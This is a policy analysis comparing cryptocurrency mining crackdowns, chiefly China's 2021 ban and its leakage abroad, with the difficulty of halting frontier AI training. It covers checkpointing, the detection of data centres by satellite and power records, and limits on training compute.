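# Why cryptocurrency mining crackdowns understate the difficulty of halting frontier AI training

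## What is being compared, and what does the comparison claim?

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to earn digital currency. It uses a great deal of electricity, and since 2021 several governments have tried to stop or limit it. China banned it nationwide in 2021. Iran and Kazakhstan restricted it over worries about their power supply, according to the US Congressional Research Service report *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). These crackdowns are rare cases of a state shutting down computing on a large scale, so they are a natural precedent for asking whether a government could halt the training of the most advanced AI models.

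Cryptocurrency mining and frontier AI training look alike from the outside, since both fill large buildings with machines that draw power day and night. But the machines compute very different things, and the value of mining crackdowns as a precedent depends on those differences.

### How mining works

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, keeps its record of payments in batches called blocks, and anyone with suitable machines can compete to add the next one. To win, a miner must find a number that, when combined with the block's contents in a fixed mathematical function, gives a result below a set target. The function scrambles its input too thoroughly for anyone to work backwards from the result they want, so miners try one number after another. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), compares this to a lottery in which more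 computing power means more tickets. A valid number proves that the miner did the work, hence the name proof-of-work mining. Since April 2024, the winner has received 3.125 new bitcoin per block, worth about $222,000 at early March 2026 prices.

Each guess is independent of the last, so a miner who has failed a billion times is no closer to the prize than one who has just started, and machines on different continents don't need to communicate while they search. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second made by one machine, a country or the whole network. When the Cambridge centre wrote, the Bitcoin network was making close to 800 quintillion guesses a second (8 × 10²⁰). At that rate, a block takes about 480 sextillion guesses, or ten minutes, on average. A miner with a share *s* of the total hash rate wins the next block with probability *s*. If the power fails for an hour, that miner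 loses only a share *s* of roughly six prizes.

The software also adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes, however many machines join or leave. Closing the mines in one country therefore does not stop the network. Once the difficulty falls, every machine still running wins more often, so a crackdown in one place raises the return on mining everywhere else.

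Most Bitcoin miners now use specialised chips, on the market since 2013, that do this one calculation very fast and are of little use for anything else. Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues surveyed 49 mining firms for the Cambridge report and found that electricity makes up over 80% of the firms' cash operating costs. They estimated that Bitcoin was using 138 terawatt-hours a year in mid-2024. In a preliminary update, the same centre raised the estimate to about 190 terawatt-hours for December 2025, as The Energy Mag reported in *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

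### How a frontier training run works

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training is the process of setting them. The chips work through a batch of data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired one, and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. The next batch then starts from the shifted weights. In its simplest form, with *w*ₜ for the weights after step *t*, the rule is

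*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*g*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. Each step needs the result of the one before, which is exactly what mining lacks. The chips that share a step must also keep exchanging partial results, so they need very fast links between them.

A frontier training run is the months-long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. The first and longest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of general data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model. The report also found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run, rather than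 from larger models alone. An order that covered only pre-training would therefore allow a good deal of progress to continue.

Clusters of this size break down often. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, cites Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips. Developers guard against such failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of a model in mid-training from which the run can resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists what a checkpoint holds besides the weights, including the running averages used to compute each update, the state of the random-number generators, the step counter and the position in the training data. Once all of this is restored, the run continues almost as before. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a recovery system in which training restarts from the last completed step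 and loses only the unfinished one.

A training run accumulates something of value, unlike mining, but a shutdown need not hurt a developer far more than a miner. The accumulated value is stored in a checkpoint file, and a developer who keeps that file keeps most of the run's progress. Training can sometimes resume on different machines. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system that can restart from a checkpoint on a cluster with a different number of chips.

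Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Running a single copy takes much less hardware than training does. But training can now include inference. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good attempts. Some chips only generate attempts, which is inference, while others use the results to update the weights. An inspector who finds a hall of chips running inference therefore cannot conclude that no training is under way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions which differences between AI workloads are hard to fake and whether chips designed for inference could be used for training. Officials closing a Bitcoin mine did not face this problem, because a specialised mining machine that is drawing power is almost certainly mining.

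### One run or the whole field

"Halting AI training" can mean two things, and confusing them causes much misunderstanding. A single-run halt stops one identified training run at one developer. A field-wide halt stops frontier training at every developer that could carry it out, including developers abroad and any newcomer that sees an opportunity once the leaders have stopped.

Proposals for a pause usually cover the whole field. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", under which nobody could train a model using more than a set number of calculations. They would enforce this with limits built into the chips, a register that tracks chips from factory to user, and controls on export and production. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sketches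 a separate plan that adds restrictions on research into better algorithms, because these let fewer chips do the same work. To address the same problem, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts regularly revise the limit on calculations.

Training a dangerous AI model might one day take only a fraction of the chips it takes now. Mining has no real equivalent of this decline, because miners use efficiency gains to make more guesses. Neumueller and colleagues found that mining hardware became 24% more efficient in a year while the network's electricity use rose by 17%, so the industry was still just as easy to spot.

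The mining crackdowns fit neither definition neatly. China's ban covered a whole industry, but only in one country. Its closest AI counterpart would be a national ban on frontier training. That would stop much more than a single run, but it would not halt the whole field as long as someone in another country could still train frontier models.

### The argument from mining to AI

Stated as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

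1. States have shut down computing on a national scale.
2. Frontier AI training is also computing that needs a great deal of electricity.
3. So states could shut down frontier AI training too.

The second premise is correct as far as it goes. US data centres, excluding cryptocurrency, used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). That is in the same range as Bitcoin's worldwide consumption, although AI training accounts for only part of the data-centre total. The argument is weak in the step from premises to conclusion, which assumes that heavy electricity use was what made mining possible to stop and that no other difference between mining and AI training matters.

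Hardly anyone has argued at length for or against the comparison. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data centre industry written with AI governance in mind, covers mining in a short appendix. It estimates that China's miners once drew about 5 gigawatts and notes that the ban greatly reduced mining there, but does not discuss the ban further. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead take their precedents from nuclear non-proliferation, the chemical weapons treaty, export controls and the sharing of vaccines during the pandemic.

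The closest empirical source is an economics paper, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*. George, Han and Salvo (2026) measured how China's mining ban changed electricity use and found that mining's move to the United States cancelled about a third of the saving. They then draw a lesson for AI, but it concerns carbon emissions, and they do not consider whether a state could stop a training run.

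### What "understate" means

The comparison claims that halting AI training would be harder than the mining crackdowns suggest. Economists use "leakage" to mean the part of a banned activity that moves to another place or another use instead of ending. If mining was easier to stop than AI training, and the crackdowns still had leakage, then a halt to AI training should go worse.

This reasoning works only if mining was easier to stop in every respect that matters to the outcome. If AI training is harder to stop in some respects and easier in others, we can't draw conclusions about it from the crackdowns until we weigh those differences.

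In some respects, AI training looks easier to halt than mining. Mining machines can run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, and George and colleagues note that miners often house them in containers that they can relocate quickly. A cluster for frontier training needs advanced cooling and fast networks, which make it hard to move. But George and colleagues also point out that most AI chips serve many purposes while most mining chips serve one, so the owner of a closed AI site has more options for the hardware.

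A halt fails if any one of its steps fails, so counting the points on each side doesn't show which halt is harder to achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mining ban has five steps and a 90% chance of success at each, given success at the one before. Its overall chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Suppose also that an AI halt is certain to succeed at four of its five steps and has a 40% chance at the other. The AI halt is easier at four of the five steps, but its overall chance of success is lower, at 40%.

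A rate of leakage that is tolerable for a mining ban could also defeat the purpose of a halt on AI training, because the two policies have different standards for success. China's stated aims for its mining ban were to cut carbon emissions and free up electricity, and a ban that keeps two thirds of its saving after leakage achieves much of both. A field-wide halt has to meet a stricter test if the reason for it is that a single very capable model could be dangerous. If a third of the work continues elsewhere, that model may still be built, only later.

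The comparison therefore has to go step by step, in the order in which a government would meet the problems:

1. **Find the sites.** Officials need to know where the machines are and, for AI, whether they are training a model or serving users.
2. **Cut them off.** The usual tool against miners was the electricity supply. It works less directly on a data centre with on-site generation, meaning power plants, turbines or generators of its own.
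3. **Keep them stopped.** A miner can start again the moment the power returns. So can a developer with a recent checkpoint, and that developer has far more to come back to.
4. **Prevent continuation elsewhere.** Miners shipped their machines abroad. An AI developer may only need to send a file to a data centre that already has the chips.
5. **Sustain the order.** A government has to want the halt enough to give the order in the first place, and then go on wanting it while the costs mount and rivals carry on.

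## What did the mining crackdowns achieve?

To compare halting AI training with the mining crackdowns, we need to know how well the crackdowns worked. We start with China's 2021 ban, which was the largest and is the most closely studied. In September 2019, miners in China accounted for 75.5% of Bitcoin's recorded hash rate, according to Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*. Their share had fallen well below that by the time of the ban, but China was still the biggest mining country. The central government announced the crackdown on 21 May 2021, and within a month all four of the main mining provinces had issued their own orders. According to George and colleagues, Sichuan ordered local electricity companies to stop supplying miners immediately.

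### Did mining in China really stop?

Bitcoin mining in China seemed to stop for two months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the country's share of the hash rate at 34.3% in June 2021 and at zero in July and August, but the recorded share was back up to 22.3% in September. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* rejects this sequence ("That didn’t happen"), because commercial miners can't move whole warehouses of machines out of a country and back in a few weeks.

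The explanation lies in how the Cambridge centre makes its estimate, which it bases on data from mining pools rather than a count of machines. Most miners belong to a pool, a group that combines its members' guesses and shares the winnings so that everyone has a steadier income. Each member connects to the pool's servers from an internet address, which gives a rough location. Four pools passed regional totals to the Cambridge researchers, who assumed that the rest of the network was spread across regions in the same way. George and colleagues put the participating pools at 32–38% of the total hash rate.

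A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country, so that the pool receives the server's address instead of the miner's. Some clearly did, because in August 2021 the data showed 4.7% of the world's mining in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, where Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing.

The hash rate of the whole network is much harder to disguise, because analysts can infer it from how quickly new blocks arrive, wherever the machines are. It fell by 38% in June 2021. Rauchs noted that this was roughly China's share before the crackdown and took this as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at once. So the shutdown was real at first, and very large, but the location data were misleading about how long it lasted.

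The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) considers a comeback on that scale within one month unlikely, because miners need time to find or build hidden sites. It suggests that a good number of miners had more probably kept going in secret, using foreign servers to hide, and switched to Chinese servers once they felt safer. Miners also earn more with a nearby server, since a slow connection can lose them a reward.

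The centre's figures support this reading. Its figures for the United States imply a worldwide hash rate of about 121 quintillion guesses a second in August, and its figures for China imply about 137 quintillion in September. The network therefore grew by about 16 quintillion, while recorded mining in China grew by 30 quintillion, so recorded mining outside China must have fallen by about 14 quintillion. The simplest explanation is that many of the "foreign" machines in the August data were in China all along, and that the ban's apparent total success was partly a measurement error.

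Mining in China has continued ever since. The latest estimate, from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, puts the country at 12.2% of the world's hash rate in mid-2026, third behind the United States and Russia (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026). Hashrate Index's estimate for late 2025 was 14.05% (TheEnergyMag, *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China*, 2025). The service combines pool data with information on machine sales and on the software that miners install, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026).

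| Date | China's share of hash rate | Quintillion guesses a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 34.3% | about 41 | CoinDesk |
| July and August 2021 | 0% (recorded) | 0 (recorded) | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.05% | 145 | TheEnergyMag |
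| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Philpot |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the share and the size of the network in that month.)

China's share has roughly halved since early 2022, but its miners now make nearly three times as many guesses because the whole network has grown. Their electricity use will have risen by less, as newer machines need less power per guess. Enforcement still seems to have some effect. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the hash rate in China fell by about a fifth, while the whole network's fell by roughly a tenth because the price of Bitcoin had halved. Philpot attributes China's decline to continuing raids on underground miners in Xinjiang.

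### How much electricity did the ban save?

Electricity records offer a check that doesn't depend on where miners say they are. George and colleagues used them to compare the four provinces that hosted about 90% of Chinese mining (Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan) with the rest of the country, month by month from January 2018 to July 2023. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the mining provinces and subtracts the change elsewhere:

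effect = (*M*after − *M*before) − (*N*after − *N*before)

Here *M* is average electricity use in the mining provinces and *N* is average use in the others. The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national economic slowdown. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ban, and the economists found no sign that they had been diverging beforehand. They also adjusted for weather, seasons and each province's long-term trend.

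They found that the ban cut electricity use by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, about 5% of earlier consumption. The total for the four provinces was 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of all the electricity used in China. That equals a constant load of 6.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than the 5 gigawatts that *Compute at Scale* estimated for Chinese mining.

The average covers large regional differences. Electricity consumption fell by 2,867 GWh a month in Inner Mongolia, 1,738 GWh in Yunnan and only 444 GWh in Xinjiang, and it did not fall in Sichuan. George and colleagues suggest that Sichuan's miners may have kept mining secretly, using power from small dams off the public grid, and that the provincial government was slower to enforce the ban. Slow enforcement seems the better explanation, because moving machines off the grid would normally have reduced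 recorded consumption too.

The estimate of 1,170 GWh is also quite uncertain statistically. Its standard error is 669 GWh, so a 95% confidence interval would include zero. A second method, which gives more weight to the comparison provinces whose past consumption most resembled that of the mining provinces, produced a smaller but more precise estimate of 1,039 GWh. The result also changed little when the economists allowed for pandemic lockdowns and a separate government campaign on energy targets. It is fairly safe to say that the ban saved electricity, but the exact amount is much less certain.

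The saving advanced the ban's stated aims. Power stations in the mining provinces burned less fossil fuel, which reduced China's carbon emissions by about 0.35%. Each mining province also sent an extra 1,679 GWh a month to the rest of the country, although new dams in Sichuan and Yunnan account for part of that.

### How much mining moved abroad?

Much of the equipment went to the United States. George and colleagues traced it through customs data, comparing mining machines with similar electronics. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States rose by about $34 million a month more than the comparison would predict. The machines went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia, and the US hash rate more than doubled.

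Monthly electricity use then rose in five US mining states, by an average of 416 GWh per state compared with the rest of the country. The increase came from commercial and industrial users, not households. Old coal plants in those states ran 1.8 hours longer per day while other states were phasing such plants out.

To calculate the leakage, the economists put Chinese provinces and US states into a single analysis. In this version, electricity use fell by 1,692 GWh a month in each of the four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of the five US states:

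(5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) ≈ 31%

The same calculation for electricity from fossil fuels gives 37%. So the paper's "31–37%" reports results for two different quantities, and the true margin of error is wider. Dividing the US increase by the 4,679 GWh from the China-only analysis instead gives leakage of about 45%.

Other problems could lower the figure. California contributes 759 GWh to the US increase, over a third of the total, yet George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Georgia had 31% of the country's hash rate at the end of 2021, against 8% for California, but Georgia's electricity use rose by only 172 GWh. Something other than mining probably explains part of California's rise. George and colleagues report that their findings hold when they treat California as a non-mining state, but its share of the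 leakage would then have to be subtracted from the sum.

On the other hand, the calculation counts only leakage to the United States. By Rauchs's figures, Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, and some of the increase must have come from Chinese equipment. However, a cruder comparison between countries found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States. About a third is a reasonable but imprecise central estimate.

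The ban had hardly any lasting effect on Bitcoin's worldwide hash rate, the total number of guesses miners make per second. The hash rate reached its low on 27 June 2021, had almost fully recovered by the end of December and set a new record in February 2022. This doesn't contradict the electricity figures, because many of the new machines would have come into use without the ban. But one would expect such a recovery from Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, which increased the rewards for the miners who remained.

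### What happened when Ethereum stopped needing miners?

George and colleagues' second study concerns another kind of leakage, in which the machines stay where they are but are used for something else. Until 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, relied on mining as Bitcoin does. On 15 September that year its software switched to a system that picks who adds the next block according to how much currency they have pledged as collateral, which takes almost no computing power. No government ordered the change, but it was a nearly perfect shutdown because Ethereum mining became worthless everywhere at once, so no one could escape by moving abroad.

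Ethereum's miners had mostly used graphics chips, which can also mine certain other coins. Right after the switch, the combined hash rate of five alternative coins rose by 245 trillion guesses a second. Ethereum's had been about 830 trillion, so the economists concluded that this increase offset roughly 30% of the switch's effect. Bitcoin mining, which needs specialised chips, hardly changed, which makes a general surge of interest in mining an unlikely cause.

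The 30% is a rough figure, as the authors acknowledge, because a guess for one coin may take more work than a guess for another. The best evidence comes from Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with a very similar puzzle, which gained 140 trillion guesses a second, or 17% of Ethereum's former total. Litecoin and Dogecoin together supplied another 60 trillion, but their miners mostly use specialised chips, so these coins may not belong in the sum. The authors expect leakage grew later, as owners sold their chips to other industries.

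Their estimate of the electricity saved is harder to believe. They found that US consumption fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GWh an hour, depending on how many days around the switch they included. Even the lowest figure amounts to nearly 5,000 GWh a month, more than their main estimate for China's entire ban. Yet they also write that Ethereum mining worldwide had used about as much energy as Paraguay or Ghana. Despite the adjustments for weather, the estimate may still include some of the seasonal drop that occurs when Americans turn off their air conditioning around mid-September. This doesn't affect the 30% leakage figure, which is based only on hash rates.

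### What do these results suggest about AI?

George and colleagues predict that, if regulated, AI companies would relocate less and reuse more of their hardware than miners did, because AI sites are harder to move than mining farms and AI chips are more versatile. They add that AI data centres are still more mobile than traditional heavy industry, and that computing work may be easier to move than the buildings, because cloud software lets a company send it to facilities in other countries.

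Reused chips remain a problem for climate policy because they still draw power, as when a chip moves from Ethereum to Ethereum Classic. A halt to training only requires that chips stop training frontier models, so moving a chip to rendering video satisfies it even though the chip still draws power. The 30% therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI training would survive a ban. Reuse might even make a halt easier to accept, since owners could keep earning money from their hardware. The danger is that they would still have working chips and could return to training without buying new ones.

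### What counted as success?

Judged by the wording of the Chinese orders, the ban failed. Sichuan ordered electricity companies to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining projects, but five years later China is still the third-largest mining country. If machines in China were about as efficient as the average in late 2025, their 14% share of Bitcoin's 190,000 GWh a year came to roughly 2,200 GWh a month, nearly half of what the ban had originally saved.

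George and colleagues nevertheless call the ban "reasonably effective", though they note that some miners resumed in defiance of it. They judge it by electricity and emissions, and a ban can do well by those measures while a good deal of mining continues.

Malaysia's crackdown targets electricity theft rather than mining itself. VnExpress' *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* explains that mining is legal for registered operators, but tampering with or bypassing a meter is a crime. Since 2020, the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), has found power being stolen for mining at 13,827 premises, according to a minister's written reply to parliament cited in a press report published by TNB. Many of the sites are small. When police in the state of Johor arrested three suspects in July 2026, they found 71 machines spread over four rented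 premises, Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports.

Miners continue to steal electricity on a large scale. Tenaga lost more than $1 billion to them between 2020 and August 2025, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). In May 2026 a deputy minister put the losses at RM700 million a year and promised more enforcement, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At about four ringgit to the dollar, both figures work out at around $175 million a year. They may not cover exactly the same losses, but neither indicates that thousands of detections have brought the theft under control.

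Thailand also measures the problem by the electricity stolen. In 2025 its Department of Special Investigation broke up three mining networks, seized more than 6,390 machines and estimated the damage to the provincial electricity authority at over 953 million baht. It also found evidence that some state officials had helped the thieves.

A government can ban mining without trying to end all of it, as Venezuela has done. In May 2026, with electricity demand at a nine-year high, the government reaffirmed a total ban, yet Philpot estimates that the country's hash rate rose by about 20% that quarter. A specialist on Venezuelan mining told him that the state runs most of the machines, using power that the national grid can't otherwise take. The crackdown targets private miners who draw on the residential grid, and is meant to keep that grid stable.

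## Are AI training sites easier to find than mining farms?

The largest AI sites are far easier to find than most mining farms, which is the strongest reason to expect AI training to be easier to stop. Mining machines guess independently, so even a single one in a spare room, drawing about 3 kilowatts, earns a proportional share of the rewards. Mining operations range from individual computers to giant warehouses, according to Truthout's *Crypto mining may use more electricity than the entire state of Washington*, and the smaller ones often need no local permit and move frequently to find cheaper electricity. Developers usually put the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run close together, though they can spread a run over several sites.

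### How large are the sites?

The best public record of the largest sites is Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a database kept by a research group that studies trends in AI. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, and these five had the most power:

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
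| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has enough power to run about 400,000 of those spare-room mining machines. The 99 sites together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five in the table account for 28% of it. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

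The record power capacity for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Some mining farms are very large too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified operations that typically use 10,000 to 30,000 machines, and the largest are known to have as many as 100,000, according to EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports*. The largest farms therefore overlap in size with AI training sites, but the important difference is that mining also works at a small scale. If a crackdown closes every mining warehouse, people can still mine in spare rooms and rented shops, where each machine works as well as it would anywhere else,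 whereas a rented shop full of AI chips can't train a frontier model.

### What gives a large site away?

Electricity is usually the first clue to an AI training site's location. A grid connection of hundreds of megawatts can take years to arrange, and the utility has to know where the power is going. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking the future 150-megawatt substation for xAI's first Colossus data centre. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts, and the utility was preparing to add another 150 that autumn, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even a company in a hurry needed more than a year and a good deal of public paperwork to reach 300 megawatts.

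Power requests also produce false leads. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for electricity without firm plans to build. Officials therefore need to check what physically exists at a site.

Satellite images help locate AI training sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Permit applications for the generators also help. Most generators run on diesel and pollute the air, so US owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings.

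The researchers usually combine several such clues. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, they accidentally found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is accurate enough to tell a frontier site from a minor one.

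Outsiders can also use images to check what a company has told the public. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15. Ordinary images show little about whether a finished site is running, but DataCentreNews UK reports that thermal satellites can detect its heat day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

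Chip sales can also help show who owns AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who has bought the chips, mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers disclose, along with analysts' figures and press reports. At the end of 2025, just five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. In Malaysia, by comparison, the electricity company has found illegal mining at nearly 14,000 separate premises.

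Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies and often keep secret which data centres they use. To halt a single training run, officials might have to make the developer or the cloud company say where it is running.

### How complete is the public record?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, reported an often-quoted figure: Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced far more chips to their owners, assigning 15.7 million, or 78%, to a company.

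The 15% is now out of date. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Its researchers mainly cover sites that opened in 2024 or later, concentrate on the largest and started with the United States, so most of the rest isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI is a small private group, and it tripled its coverage using public documents and commercial images. The earlier figure therefore reflected the effort spent more than how well the sites were hidden.

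Coverage outside the United States is thinner but growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its computing power is about 5% of Colossus 2's.

A government can also question utilities and chip sellers on its own territory and order owners to declare their sites. Finding the known frontier sites would therefore be a small part of the work of a national halt, and much easier than finding all of a country's miners. A foreign government would find this harder, but it should still be able to locate sites of several hundred megawatts.

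### How small can a site be before it disappears?

Koopmanschap and Barten look at what happens when a halt has to cover smaller sites as well. They assume an agreement under which inspectors monitor every group of AI chips powerful enough to break the rules, and they divide enforcement into three problems:

- **Preventing escape:** inspectors must make sure that nobody breaks the rules at a monitored site.
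- **Controlling new chips:** every new chip must go to a monitored site.
- **Finding hidden capacity:** inspectors must locate existing chips that their owners haven't declared.

They expect preventing escape to remain possible however low the limit is, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. They are also fairly optimistic about new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden capacity, because the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The table summarizes their reasoning.

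| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a cluster of towers beside a small building stands out.

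Their main evidence that satellites can find sites of this size is a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to judge whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites cannot be detected, because a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

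The result for large sites also needs some caution, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A countrywide search would produce a very long list of suspected sites even with a low rate of false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from scratch by satellite, because many of the buildings look generic, and it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Cooling equipment isn't always visible either. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Satellite images work best when analysts already have a likely location from another source.

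Whether 10 megawatts is small enough depends on what the halt forbids. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set their limit at 10²⁵ calculations per model. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second. If we assume that training achieves 30% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the limit in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 million seconds,

or about 19 days. A site with 1,000 chips, whose cooling equipment would suit a hospital, would need a little over six months. A run on 100,000 chips for three months would use nearly 50 times as many calculations as the limit allows. So a halt aimed only at training on today's frontier scale concerns sites that are easy to see, while a strict limit also has to catch sites at or below the edge of what satellites can find. Better algorithms would force that limit lower still.

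### Can electricity use identify AI training?

Electricity records can narrow the search, but a large, steady load isn't necessarily an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that mining farms, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power around the clock. They cite 137 US mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. According to the American Public Power Association, that capacity figure covers only 101 of the sites, which average about 100 megawatts each. A mine of that size and an AI data centre would look much the same on an ordinary electricity bill.

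A government may also know little about large computing sites on its own soil. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) counted those 137 sites, but EUCI reports that the agency had locations for only 52 of them. The EIA started an emergency survey of miners to learn more, then discontinued it.

Official data on AI sites aren't much better. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched pilot surveys of energy use at data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area. Senator Warren's office (2026) noted in April that the surveys were voluntary and that each of the 196 companies was asked to report on only one data centre. At that time, the EIA was planning a mandatory survey to follow. The gaps in the data seem to reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of means, since federal law already lets the EIA require information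 from major energy users.

A finer measurement of power use might identify an AI data centre and also reveal whether its chips are training a model or serving users (inference). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that relies on the rhythm of training. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because all the chips work in sync, the whole site's power use rises and falls with it. Inference lacks this regular cycle because it serves many requests that start and finish at different times.

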